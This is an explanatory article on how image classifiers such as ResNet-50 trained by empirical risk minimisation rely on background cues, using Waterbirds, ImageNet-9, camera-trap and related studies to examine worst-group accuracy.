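# Background reliance and worst-group accuracy in image classifiers trained by empirical risk minimisation

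## What are empirical risk minimisation, background cues and worst-group accuracy?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Engineers make one by fitting a neural network to examples with known labels. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the parameters with the lowest average error on those examples. ERM does not restrict which parts of the picture the network uses. If nearly every training photograph of a cow has grass in it, grass predicts the label "cow" almost as well as the animal does. A classifier that relies on the grass will do well on similar photographs but can misclassify a cow on a beach.

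Such pairings are common in ordinary photo collections. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs on which many vision networks are first trained. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) note in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most of its "butterfly" images also show flowers, and most of its "tench" images show an angler holding the fish, a freshwater species.

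Average accuracy is a poor measure of background reliance because the images that expose it are usually as rare in the test data as in the training data. Researchers therefore group the test images by combination of object and background, measure accuracy on each group and report the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from one network, ResNet-50, and one dataset, Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their ResNet-50, after ordinary ERM training, scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group.

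### The training objective

Take a training set of $n$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and let $\theta$ stand for all the adjustable parameters of the network. A loss function $\ell$ turns each prediction into a penalty. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A confident correct answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. ERM then picks

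$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Risk is the expected loss on new images from the same source as the training images. It can't be computed because nobody knows the full distribution of images, so the average loss on the training set, called the empirical risk, is used instead. This is reasonable as long as future images are of the same kinds as the training images and occur in similar proportions.

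Every image has the same weight in the formula, $1/n$. If the images fall into groups, with $n_g$ images in group $g$ and an average loss of $L_g(\theta)$ inside it, the same objective reads

$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g(\theta).$$

A group that makes up 1% of the data therefore has 1% of the say in the objective. (Group DRO, a remedy that needs to know each training image's group, puts the largest $L_g$ in place of this weighted sum.)

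The formula doesn't specify choices such as how long to train or how strongly to penalise large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues trained for 300 passes through the Waterbirds images, in batches of 128 and without altering the images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 100 passes in batches of 32, with random crops and mirroring. Both count as ERM, so any "ERM accuracy" figure is specific to the training settings used.

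### ResNet-50

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers: it passes an image through successive banks of small filters whose values it acquires in training. For present purposes it has two parts. The feature extractor, $f$, covers everything up to the last layer and turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, the features. The last layer is linear. For each class it takes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant,

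$$z = W f(x) + b,$$

and the class with the largest entry in $z$ is the prediction. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ together hold only 4,098 numbers, a tiny share of the network's parameters.

A classifier might rely on the background because its feature extractor fails to encode the object, or because its last layer gives the background too much weight even though the extractor encodes both. These faults need quite different repairs, and the second is far easier to fix.

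Researchers rarely train ResNet-50 on Waterbirds from random starting values. Instead, they fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large set of other photographs. They replace its last layer with a new one for the Waterbirds classes, then continue training the whole network on the Waterbirds images. Kirichenko and colleagues call this the common practice on Waterbirds, and found that worst-group accuracy under ERM dropped from 74.9% to 6.9% without the ImageNet training. They attribute the drop to Waterbirds being too small for a network to learn good features from scratch.

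### Core features, spurious features and groups

The core feature is the part of the input that defines the label, such as the bird in a bird photograph. A spurious feature, such as the background, predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. The correlation is real in the training data, and using it lowers the loss. It is called spurious because the task is to classify the bird regardless of background, so a gull in a forest should still be labelled a gull.

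Someone has to judge which features will stay reliable outside the training distribution, because the training data alone cannot determine this. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites a formal version of this point, in which two causal models can produce exactly the same training distribution but differ in which feature stays reliable elsewhere.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, write the label as $y$ and the spurious attribute as $a$, and define a group as the pair $g = (y, a)$. Two kinds of bird (the label) and two kinds of background (the attribute) make four groups. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, where label and background match. The minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

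Let $\text{Acc}_g$ be the share of test images in group $g$ that the classifier gets right. Then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g,$$

$$\text{worst-group gap} = \text{average accuracy} - \text{worst-group accuracy}.$$

Some papers report worst-group error instead, which is one minus worst-group accuracy.

One reason to use worst-group accuracy is that it is a lower bound on accuracy when the proportions of the four groups change. If the classifier is used where the groups occur in new proportions $q_g$, its accuracy is $\sum_g q_g \text{Acc}_g$. This is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when all the images come from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues use the same reasoning for the loss. The bound may not hold if the images within a group change, for instance if new photographs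 show unfamiliar species.

A large gap can also reflect other differences between groups, so it does not by itself measure background reliance. In real datasets, one group may have more wrong labels than another, as Sagawa and colleagues pointed out in 2020. Waterbirds has some of this problem too.

### How Waterbirds is built

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs with a species label for each bird and a mask marking its pixels. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as albatrosses and gulls) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and every other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird using its mask and pasted it onto an image from Places, a dataset of scene photographs. Water backgrounds show the ocean or a natural lake, and land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest.

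In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Because they chose the backgrounds themselves, they know the group of every image for certain, and anyone can repeat the procedure with a different percentage. The drawback is that the images are artificial, not real photographs. Researchers still use the dataset regularly, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026).

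*ExMap* (2024) gives the group sizes in all three parts of the dataset:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the same four training counts but assign them to different groups, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. That assignment cannot be right, because Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group with 56 training images as waterbirds on land.

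Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, which makes a land background a stronger cue for a landbird than a water background is for a waterbird. Only 56 of the 3,554 training images with a land background (1.6%) show a waterbird, while 184 of the 1,241 with a water background (14.8%) show a landbird. Waterbirds on land are the smallest group and have the most misleading background, so it is unsurprising that they tend to have the lowest accuracy.

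Some of the labels are wrong, and a corrected version of the dataset exists. Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) reported in *MaskTune* that some landbirds were labelled as waterbirds and that some images contained several birds. Alavi traces the wrong labels to the script that assigns the classes, which searches for waterbird names as strings of letters. "Western" contains "tern", so the script labelled species such as the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee as waterbirds. This raises the share of waterbirds from 21.1% to about 23%, so somewhat under a tenth of the waterbird labels are false. A classifier that correctly identifies a meadowlark as a landbird is marked wrong, and the error counts against one of the two smaller groups of test images, which are the most likely to have the lowest accuracy.

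### Balanced test sets and re-weighted averages

The validation and test sets split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds instead of following the 95% rule. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings such as the length of training, and the test set to calculate the final scores. The four groups are still not all the same size because the classes are unequal, with 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds in the test set.

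Sagawa and colleagues did this to get usable estimates for the rare groups. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would have contained about 64 waterbirds on land instead of 642. For a classifier that is right 60% of the time on such images, the standard error of the measured accuracy would be about 6 percentage points with 64 images and about 2 with 642.

The even split in the validation set is less realistic. An engineer would normally set aside a random part of the training data for validation, and that part would be as lopsided as the rest. On Waterbirds, it would contain around 13 waterbirds on land, far too few for choosing training settings by worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would probably be harder and noisier with such a validation set.

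Balancing creates a problem for the other half of the comparison, though. Average accuracy is supposed to describe performance on images with the same mix as the training data, and the test set no longer has that mix. The usual solution is to compute the accuracy of each group on the test set and then average the four with the training proportions as weights:

$$\text{average accuracy} = 0.730\,A_{\text{land, land}} + 0.038\,A_{\text{land, water}} + 0.012\,A_{\text{water, land}} + 0.220\,A_{\text{water, water}},$$

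where the first subscript is the bird and the second the background. Kirichenko and colleagues follow this convention, and *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the same procedure. A plain average over the test images is a different number, sometimes wildly different, so average accuracies from two papers are comparable only if both used the same weights.

With these weights, the average also changes little when a classifier fails on a small group. If a classifier went from classifying every waterbird on land correctly to misclassifying all of them, with nothing else changed, its re-weighted average would fall by 1.2 points.

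### A classifier that reads only the background

A classifier could ignore the bird and answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water and "landbird" whenever it is land. If it always identified the background correctly, it would be right about all 3,498 landbirds on land and all 1,057 waterbirds on water in the training set, for an accuracy of 95.0% (4,555 of 4,795). It would be wrong about every image in the two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

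The group accuracies on the test set are the same (100% or 0%), so the re-weighted average is again 95.0%, the worst-group accuracy is 0% and the gap is 95.0 points. The plain average over the test images is 50%, because half of them have the "wrong" background.

Two other imaginary classifiers provide a comparison for those numbers. One labels every image "landbird". The other uses only the bird and classifies 90% of the images in each group correctly.

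| Classifier | Average, re-weighted | Average, plain test set | Worst group | Gap (from re-weighted average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 95.0 points |
| Always "landbird" | 76.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 76.8 points |
| Bird only, 90% right | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 points |

Selecting by the re-weighted average would favour the background-only classifier over the one that uses the bird. A classifier that always answers "landbird" also has a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though it ignores the background. Diagnosing background reliance therefore requires looking at the accuracy of every group. A classifier that relies on the background has high accuracy where background and bird agree and low accuracy where they don't, in both classes.

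A trained ResNet-50 relies less on the background than the background-only classifier does. With these proportions, a classifier that uses only whether the background is land or water can score at most 95.0%. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues scored 97.3%, so it must have used some information from the birds.

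## What shows that a trained ResNet-50 uses the background?

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made the background predictive when they built Waterbirds, so failures there could reflect an unusual training set. Tests on ordinary photographs address this problem. Some researchers test a classifier on photographs from new places and count the extra errors. Others cut out the object, put it in front of a different scene and check whether the prediction changes. Swapping the scene is more informative about background reliance, because photographs from a new place differ in more than their backgrounds.

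### Camera traps at familiar and new locations

A camera trap is a fixed camera that takes a photograph when something warm or moving passes in front of it. All the photographs from one trap have nearly the same background, and no photographer chooses the view. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images of 15 classes of animal, such as bobcats and coyotes, from 20 traps in the American Southwest. They trained on ten locations. One test set came from the same ten locations on other days, and another came from nine locations not used in training.

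The classifier was an Inception-v3, another convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, rather than a ResNet-50. It misclassified 19.06% of the test images from locations in its training data and 41.04% of those from new locations. The two test sets had a similar overall mix of species, so species mix probably doesn't explain the difference.

Beery and colleagues then trained and tested a classifier on images cropped to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scene. Error fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22.0 points to 11.4, as one would expect if the first classifier had been using the surroundings, but error was still more than twice as high at new locations. Some of the remaining gap may be due to background, since the box also contains the ground under the animal, but some is probably due to differences between traps in lighting,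 camera angle and sometimes the kind of flash. The experiment is good evidence that accuracy at familiar locations overstates accuracy elsewhere, but only suggestive evidence that the classifier uses the background.

Training on all the images instead of a quarter of them, without adding locations, raised accuracy on cropped animals at new locations only slightly, from 80.6% to 83.4%.

### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

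Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a test that changes the background and very little else. They grouped ImageNet classes into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish) to make a dataset called ImageNet-9, which has 450 test photographs per class.

To separate object from scene, they started with the boxes that ImageNet provides to mark the object in many of its photographs. Within each box, they used an algorithm called GrabCut to pick out the object's pixels, the foreground. To get a background without the object, they covered the whole box with copies of a strip from the rest of the picture. They also checked the test images by hand and removed very bad cut-outs.

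They then pasted the foregrounds onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same test set, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so an insect gets the background of another insect photograph. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a photograph of a randomly chosen class, so it is unrelated to the correct label.

Xiao and colleagues measure background reliance by the drop in accuracy from Mixed-Same to Mixed-Rand, which they call the background gap. The two sets show the same foregrounds, and the only systematic difference between them is whether the background fits the class. In both sets, pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. Either flaw could change the accuracy, so comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would be misleading.

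They measured it for a ResNet-50 pretrained on all of ImageNet and for one that they trained on the nine classes only:

| Test images | ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet | ResNet-50 trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

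Both networks score about 96% on the original photographs, so an ordinary test would not distinguish them, yet one network's gap is more than twice the other's. Each test set has 4,050 images, so the sampling error of the difference is about 1 percentage point, and even the smaller gap is well above that.

The pretrained network loses 19.9 points between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but 13.9 of those points are already lost in Mixed-Same, the control. That leaves 6.0 points as the estimated effect of the background, which would have appeared more than three times as large without the control. The estimate could be too low, because the bird class in ImageNet-9 covers 52 narrower ImageNet classes, and a background from one kind of bird may be wrong for another. With Mixed-Same as the control, any loss from that mismatch is treated as damage from pasting.

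The measure also gives a sensible result when the background should not matter. For a ResNet-50 that Xiao and colleagues trained on randomised backgrounds, the two accuracies were almost identical (71.3% and 71.5%).

It isn't clear why pretraining on all of ImageNet reduces the gap. Xiao and colleagues thought that narrower classes might make a network rely more on the object, but training on 144 narrow classes instead of nine broad ones reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. Larger training sets made no noticeable difference. This matters for Waterbirds because researchers usually start from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which depends less on the background.

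### Background-only accuracy and worst-case backgrounds

The last row of the table gives the accuracy on images with the object covered up, where guessing would score 11.1%. The nine-class network's 43.6% is strong evidence that backgrounds carry usable information about the class. The pretrained network's 17.8% is much weaker evidence, because object size alone could account for it. The covered box still shows roughly how large the object was, and a network that Xiao and colleagues trained on foregrounds against plain black reached 22.6% on the same images.

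Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a network needs the original background to classify an image correctly. A ResNet-50 trained on a smaller version of the nine-class set classified about 35% of the test images correctly in the original but incorrectly in Mixed-Rand. This count has no Mixed-Same control, so it includes images that failed because of the pasting. The network scored 86.0% on the originals, 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand, which suggests that 35% is too high. The original background misled the network on only 3% of the images.

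They then searched for the most damaging background for each foreground. For 87.5% of foregrounds, at least one background made the classifier predict the background's class. Some backgrounds caused errors on many objects. With one insect background, the nine-class ResNet-50 labelled 52% of the non-insect foregrounds as insects. Because the 87.5% figure comes from a worst-case search, it does not predict error rates on everyday photographs. With randomly chosen backgrounds, the nine-class ResNet-50 was still right 75.6% of the time.

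Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on background-only images, but their accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose faster, so the background gap tended to narrow. The trend is loose, since ResNet-50 has the smallest gap of the five pretrained networks that Xiao and colleagues tabulated, even though two of the others are more accurate.

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) independently found the same pattern in 32 networks. When they covered the object with a white patch, accuracy over the 1,000 ImageNet classes ranged from 0.89% for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to 5.88% for a far larger network. When they instead replaced the background with plain white or a texture, the stronger networks lost less accuracy. These results are compatible because a network can detect a background cue and still give it little weight when the object is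 clear.

### ImageNet-OOC1k and graded mismatch

In ImageNet-9, a background either matches the class or doesn't. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k in *How Far Is Too Far?* to measure what happens as the mismatch grows. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes using an image generator under human supervision, and pasted in cut-out objects from 918 classes.

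Their measure of mismatch comes from the last layer of pretrained classifiers. Each row of the weight matrix $W$ belongs to one class, and classes that look alike tend to have similar rows. For classes $i$ and $j$ with rows $u_i$ and $u_j$, the distance is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_j \rVert}.$$

Bersch and colleagues put these distances on a common scale and averaged them over ten classifiers, including ResNet-50. For each background, they then ranked the object classes by their distance from the class of the erased object. If the erased object was a hen, for example, another bird is a close match.

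They tested 35 pretrained models on 953,862 of these composites. Accuracy fell in every model between the 25 nearest ranks and the 25 farthest, by about 9 to 19 points, with an average of 14.5.

For ResNet-50, the fall was 11.5 points with distances from its own last layer and averaged 10.5 points with distances from eight other classifiers. Bersch and colleagues made this comparison because a scale based on ResNet-50's weights might predict ResNet-50's mistakes for trivial reasons. The one-point difference suggests that this is not the main reason for the fall.

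On backgrounds with no object, six representative models, including ResNet-50, averaged 13.3% accuracy, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 scored towards the lower end of the 35 models on this test.

Although accuracy fell with distance on average, it tended to rise for 76 of the 260 backgrounds. The backgrounds that interfered most were mainly nature scenes, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often helped. Waterbirds uses only nature scenes, so its backgrounds may be among the more damaging.

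The result also depends on the definition of distance. When Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by their place in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then recovered at large distances. The steady decline therefore holds for distances based on how classifiers separate the classes, but not for every reasonable measure of similarity.

### Could pasting explain the results?

A pasted object can have hard edges, the wrong lighting or an implausible size, and a classifier might fail for any of those reasons. In ImageNet-9, Mixed-Same controls for most of these problems. In ImageNet-OOC1k, every image in the comparison is a composite, so pasting could explain the decline only if distant pairings were also pasted less realistically.

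Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties of the composites, including the size and position of the object, and found that they hardly varied with distance. Adjusting for placement, size and the average difficulty of each background and each cut-out reduced the decline from 14.46 points to 9.93, but it remained in all 35 models. In a separate sample of 30,000 composites, adjusting for contrast at the object's edge made almost no difference. They could not fully rule out visual clashes specific to one pairing of object and background, such as an object lit from the left in a scene lit from the right.

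Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, directly tested the effect of pasting by cutting out each object and pasting it back into its own photograph. Li kept a classifier only if its number of correct answers on 800 such images changed by no more than eight.

The main test used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into halves, used one half to find the pairing of objects with backgrounds that gave the lowest accuracy, and tested the other half on that pairing with new photographs. The 14 classifiers that passed the pasting check averaged 50.3% accuracy on random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. Both sets contain the same objects and backgrounds, so poor cut-outs or generally difficult scenes cannot explain the 6.6-point drop.

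Most of that drop came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. With those objects and backgrounds excluded, the remaining drop was too uncertain to meet Li's criterion. The effect also varied widely in the half used to choose the pairing. Compared with a plain grey background, a building behind an airplane lowered accuracy by 51 points and clouds lowered it by 4. No background lowered accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points.

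Swapping the background does not always cause failure, which is some reassurance that the method itself isn't producing the result. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports a test of a seal detector on 660 composites of seals in settings such as offices and cities. The detector missed the seal in only 42 (6.4%). However, detectors may be less sensitive to the background than classifiers. Beery and colleagues found that performance fell less at new locations for programs that locate animals than for programs that name them.

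### When the background is legitimate evidence

People also use context, especially when an object is small or blurred, and Xiao and colleagues accept that a background can be useful evidence. For example, the sea behind a distant grey shape can help a classifier identify the shape.

The background can be very strong evidence of the class. On land backgrounds in the Waterbirds training set, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by about 62 to 1. If a bird's appearance is independent of its background within each class, a classifier that combined the two cues perfectly for this training set would answer "waterbird" on land only when the bird's appearance favoured that answer by more than 62 to 1. A clear photograph of a gull should easily provide that much evidence, but a poor one might not. The training data therefore justify some errors on the minority groups.

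This objection concerns whether background reliance is a fault and does not weaken the evidence that it exists. Xiao and colleagues reply that most ImageNet objects are easy for people to recognise, so the networks appear to depend on backgrounds more than people do. That is a plausible inference, not a measurement of human accuracy on the composites. Whether the reliance is a fault in practice depends on where the classifier will be used. The background may remain a helpful cue for years at a camera trap that supplied training images, but there is no reason to expect the same cue to hold at a new trap.

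### Why saliency maps are weaker evidence

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image, meant to show which regions most affected the classifier's output. In *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations*, Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin (2024) used Grad-CAM, a common way to make these maps, on a ResNet-50 trained by ERM on Waterbirds. For randomly selected test images, the maps mostly highlighted the background, including when the network was wrong.

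Such pictures are easy to understand, but they rely on judging a few examples by eye. They also don't show how many predictions would change with a different background, and a worst-group gap depends on that number.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on networks whose reliance they already knew. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) in one class of the training images. They trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50 on hand and knee X-rays and on dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many switched to the cue's class. They classed a network as reliant if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

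The saliency methods could detect a visible cue, such as the tag, when the researchers knew what to look for. They did worse on the blurred background and could not reliably reveal a cue that nobody suspected. They also marked the cue as important in networks that did not rely on it. In a study with 200 participants, none of the explanation methods helped people detect a cue they had not been told about, and a saliency method gave no clear help even when people knew about possible cues.

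Adebayo and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and the background in Waterbirds is a visible cue that researchers already suspect, which is the favourable case for a heatmap. The false alarms are still a problem because a heatmap can highlight the background even when the network would give the same answer without it. Removing the backgrounds from Waterbirds images and measuring each group's accuracy again would directly test whether the network relies on them.

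## How far does worst-group accuracy fall when backgrounds are imbalanced?

How far worst-group accuracy falls depends on the training settings as well as the images. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 by ERM on the same Waterbirds images with three different settings and got worst-group accuracies of 60.0%, 21.3% and 6.7%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% each time.

### Memorised and unfitted minority images

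The standard run lasted 300 passes, long enough for the network to classify every training image correctly. Another run used a stronger weight penalty, a term $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ added to the loss to discourage large parameters. This run raised $\lambda$ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 and used a lower learning rate to keep training stable. The last run kept the standard settings but stopped after one pass.

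| ERM training | Average, training images | Average, test images | Worst group, training images | Worst group, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong weight penalty | 97.6% | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass | 86.2% | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

In the standard run, accuracy fell by 2.7 points on average between training and test images, but by 40 points for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) informally call this memorising, meaning that the network fits the minority images using patterns that don't carry over to new ones. The network had millions of parameters and only 56 training images of waterbirds on land, so it could separate each one from the landbirds by some peculiarity of that photograph.

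A strong penalty forces the network to get some training images wrong. Waterbirds on land have only 1.2% of the weight in the average loss, so errors on them raise it very little. The worst-group training accuracy was 35.7%, or 20 of 56 images. After a single pass through the training data it was 7.1%, probably 4 of 56. Here the network fails on new minority images mainly because it never fitted the ones in the training set.

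The one-pass network behaves much like the imaginary background-only classifier. (Its average is lower on training images than on test images, probably because the training figure includes predictions from early in the pass.)

A stronger penalty and early stopping are standard protections against overfitting, and both narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Under ERM, however, they did so by lowering training accuracy on the rare group. The same settings are useful for Group DRO, which minimises the worst group's loss regardless of that group's size. When Sagawa and colleagues searched over penalties and training lengths for ERM, using worst-group validation accuracy to choose when to stop, worst-group accuracy reached only 63.7%.

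The pattern also appears in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs used to train networks to tell blond hair from dark hair. Gender is the spurious feature, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. With standard training, ResNet-50 averaged 94.8% accuracy but scored 41.1% on its worst group, even though it correctly classified 99.9% of that group's training images. Worst-group accuracy was 37.8% with the strong penalty and 25.0% with early stopping.

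### Changing how often bird and background match

Kirichenko and colleagues varied the training images rather than the training settings. In the usual Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird type in 95% of images. They made a 100% version by discarding the 240 minority images, a 50% version by changing the backgrounds of just enough birds, and a version with every bird on plain grey. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on each set and tested each model on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against grey.

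| Training images | Worst group, test birds on scenes | Worst group, test birds on grey | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% match | 91.9% | 94.7% | 2.8 points |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% | 19.9 points |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94% | about 56 points |
| Grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% | 20.3 points |

When test images keep their scene backgrounds, worst-group accuracy falls by 18 points as the share of training images with matching backgrounds rises from 50% to 95%, then by another 35 points as it rises to 100%. On grey backgrounds, it hardly changes. Even the network trained without minority images recognises about 94% or more of each kind of bird on grey. The birds are the same in both tests, so difficulty in recognising them cannot explain that network's 38.4% worst-group accuracy on scenes.

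A scene could cause errors by being a misleading cue or by making the bird harder to pick out. The 50% network helps separate these explanations because backgrounds and birds were uncorrelated in its fine-tuning images. It lost only 2.8 points when scenes replaced the grey. Subtracting 2.8 points from the other networks' losses gives an estimate of the loss due to the correlation: about 17 points for the 95% network and 53 for the 100% network.

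The two columns are not exactly comparable, because worst-group accuracy is the lowest of four scores on scenes but the lowest of only two on grey images, which are grouped into landbirds and waterbirds. The lowest of four scores tends to be lower than the lowest of two, even for a network that ignores the background. This effect can't account for much here, because the 50% network's loss of 2.8 points already includes it.

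The grey-only network had no Waterbirds scenes to learn from, yet it lost about as much accuracy on scenes as the 95% network did. A network fine-tuned on plain backgrounds may be less accurate on scenes simply because they are unfamiliar, or this one may have kept associations between birds and habitats from ImageNet. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so a drop from grey to scenes doesn't by itself show that a network learned a spurious correlation from its Waterbirds training images. The comparison with the 50% network is stronger evidence of that.

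Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the network's class scores before they are converted into a prediction. The score for a complete image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird on grey and for the background without the bird. The background of a mismatched image therefore shifts the score towards the wrong class by roughly the same amount for any bird. Only a sufficiently distinctive bird can outweigh that shift, which would explain why a network can misclassify a gull in a forest but recognise the same gull on grey.

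They then reversed the task, training networks to name the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell by almost the same amount as before, from 93.2% when birds and backgrounds matched in 50% of training images to 77.4% at 95% and 36.1% at 100%. A correlated cue can therefore lower worst-group accuracy by a similar amount whether it is the bird or the background. However, a network trained on backgrounds alone still scored 91.8% when birds appeared in the test images, while one trained on birds alone scored 75.2% when scenes appeared. Unfamiliar scenes seem to disrupt bird recognition more than unfamiliar birds disrupt scene recognition.

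### How reliable are these figures?

The 73.8% worst-group accuracy for the 95% network is a single score, and a poor guide to what another run at these settings would give. Elsewhere in their paper, Kirichenko and colleagues report only 24.1% for a network with the same learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and image alterations. The main stated difference is that this network trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 50. With a weight penalty one-tenth as strong, the average over several runs was 74.9%.

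Repeated runs give firmer evidence that removing the minority images greatly lowers worst-group accuracy. Over five runs on Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that it fell from 74.9% to 31.9%, while the re-weighted average fell only from 98.1% to 96.0%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 46.9% to 21.7%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* reports a similar fall on Waterbirds over five runs, from 74.9% to 33.4%, with the plain test average falling from 93.6% to 68.4%.

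Three levels of correlation are too few to show the shape of the fall in worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues tested more levels on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each class usually has its own colour. They used a small convolutional network without pretraining, so the values don't apply to ResNet-50.

| Share of digits in the usual colour | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
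| No correlation | 94.5% |
| 80% | 85.1% |
| 90% | 66.0% |
| 95% | 40.8% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% |
| 100% | 0.0% |

Worst-group accuracy already falls noticeably when 80% of training images follow the background pattern, and it falls much more steeply above that. At 99.5%, one training image in 200 breaks the pattern, which was too few to help the network at all on its worst group. *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023), which includes tests on skin-cancer images, also reports that models learn and use weak correlations. There may be no level of imbalance below which a network ignores the cue.

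### Correlation, minority count and class imbalance

"Imbalance" can mean a high share of images in which background and label match (a strong correlation), a small absolute number in which they don't (a small minority count), or unequal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds regardless of background (class imbalance). *Change is Hard* (2023) defines spurious correlation and class imbalance as separate problems but notes that datasets often contain several such problems at once. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) likewise found that the common test datasets combine large class and group imbalances.

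Kirichenko and colleagues' training sets all have the same class ratio, because changing backgrounds doesn't change the birds and discarding the minority images removes about 5% of each class. However, the number of minority images falls as the correlation rises. The 50% set has about 560 waterbirds on land, the 95% set has 56 and the 100% set has none.

One way to separate the two is to discard majority images. *Simple data balancing* tested a version of this in which every group is cut to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in all. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2022), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, list the resulting worst-group accuracy as 89.1%. Set beside the earlier results, it gives this comparison:

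| Training set | Background matches | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds per waterbird | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New backgrounds | 50% | about 560 | 3.3 | 91.9% |
| Original proportions | 95% | 56 | 3.3 | 73.8% |
| Minority images removed | 100% | 0 | 3.3 | 38.4% |
| Every group cut to 56 | 50% | 56 | 1.0 | 89.1% |

The original and cut-down sets both contain 56 waterbirds on land. The cut-down set has less than 5% as many images overall, yet training on it gives a worst-group accuracy about 15 points higher. A shortage of waterbirds on land therefore cannot fully explain ERM's low score on the original set, since 56 are enough for nearly 90% accuracy when the background no longer predicts the label. The 15-point difference is not a precise estimate of the effect of the correlation between background and label, because cutting the groups also equalised the classes and the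 two experiments used different training settings.

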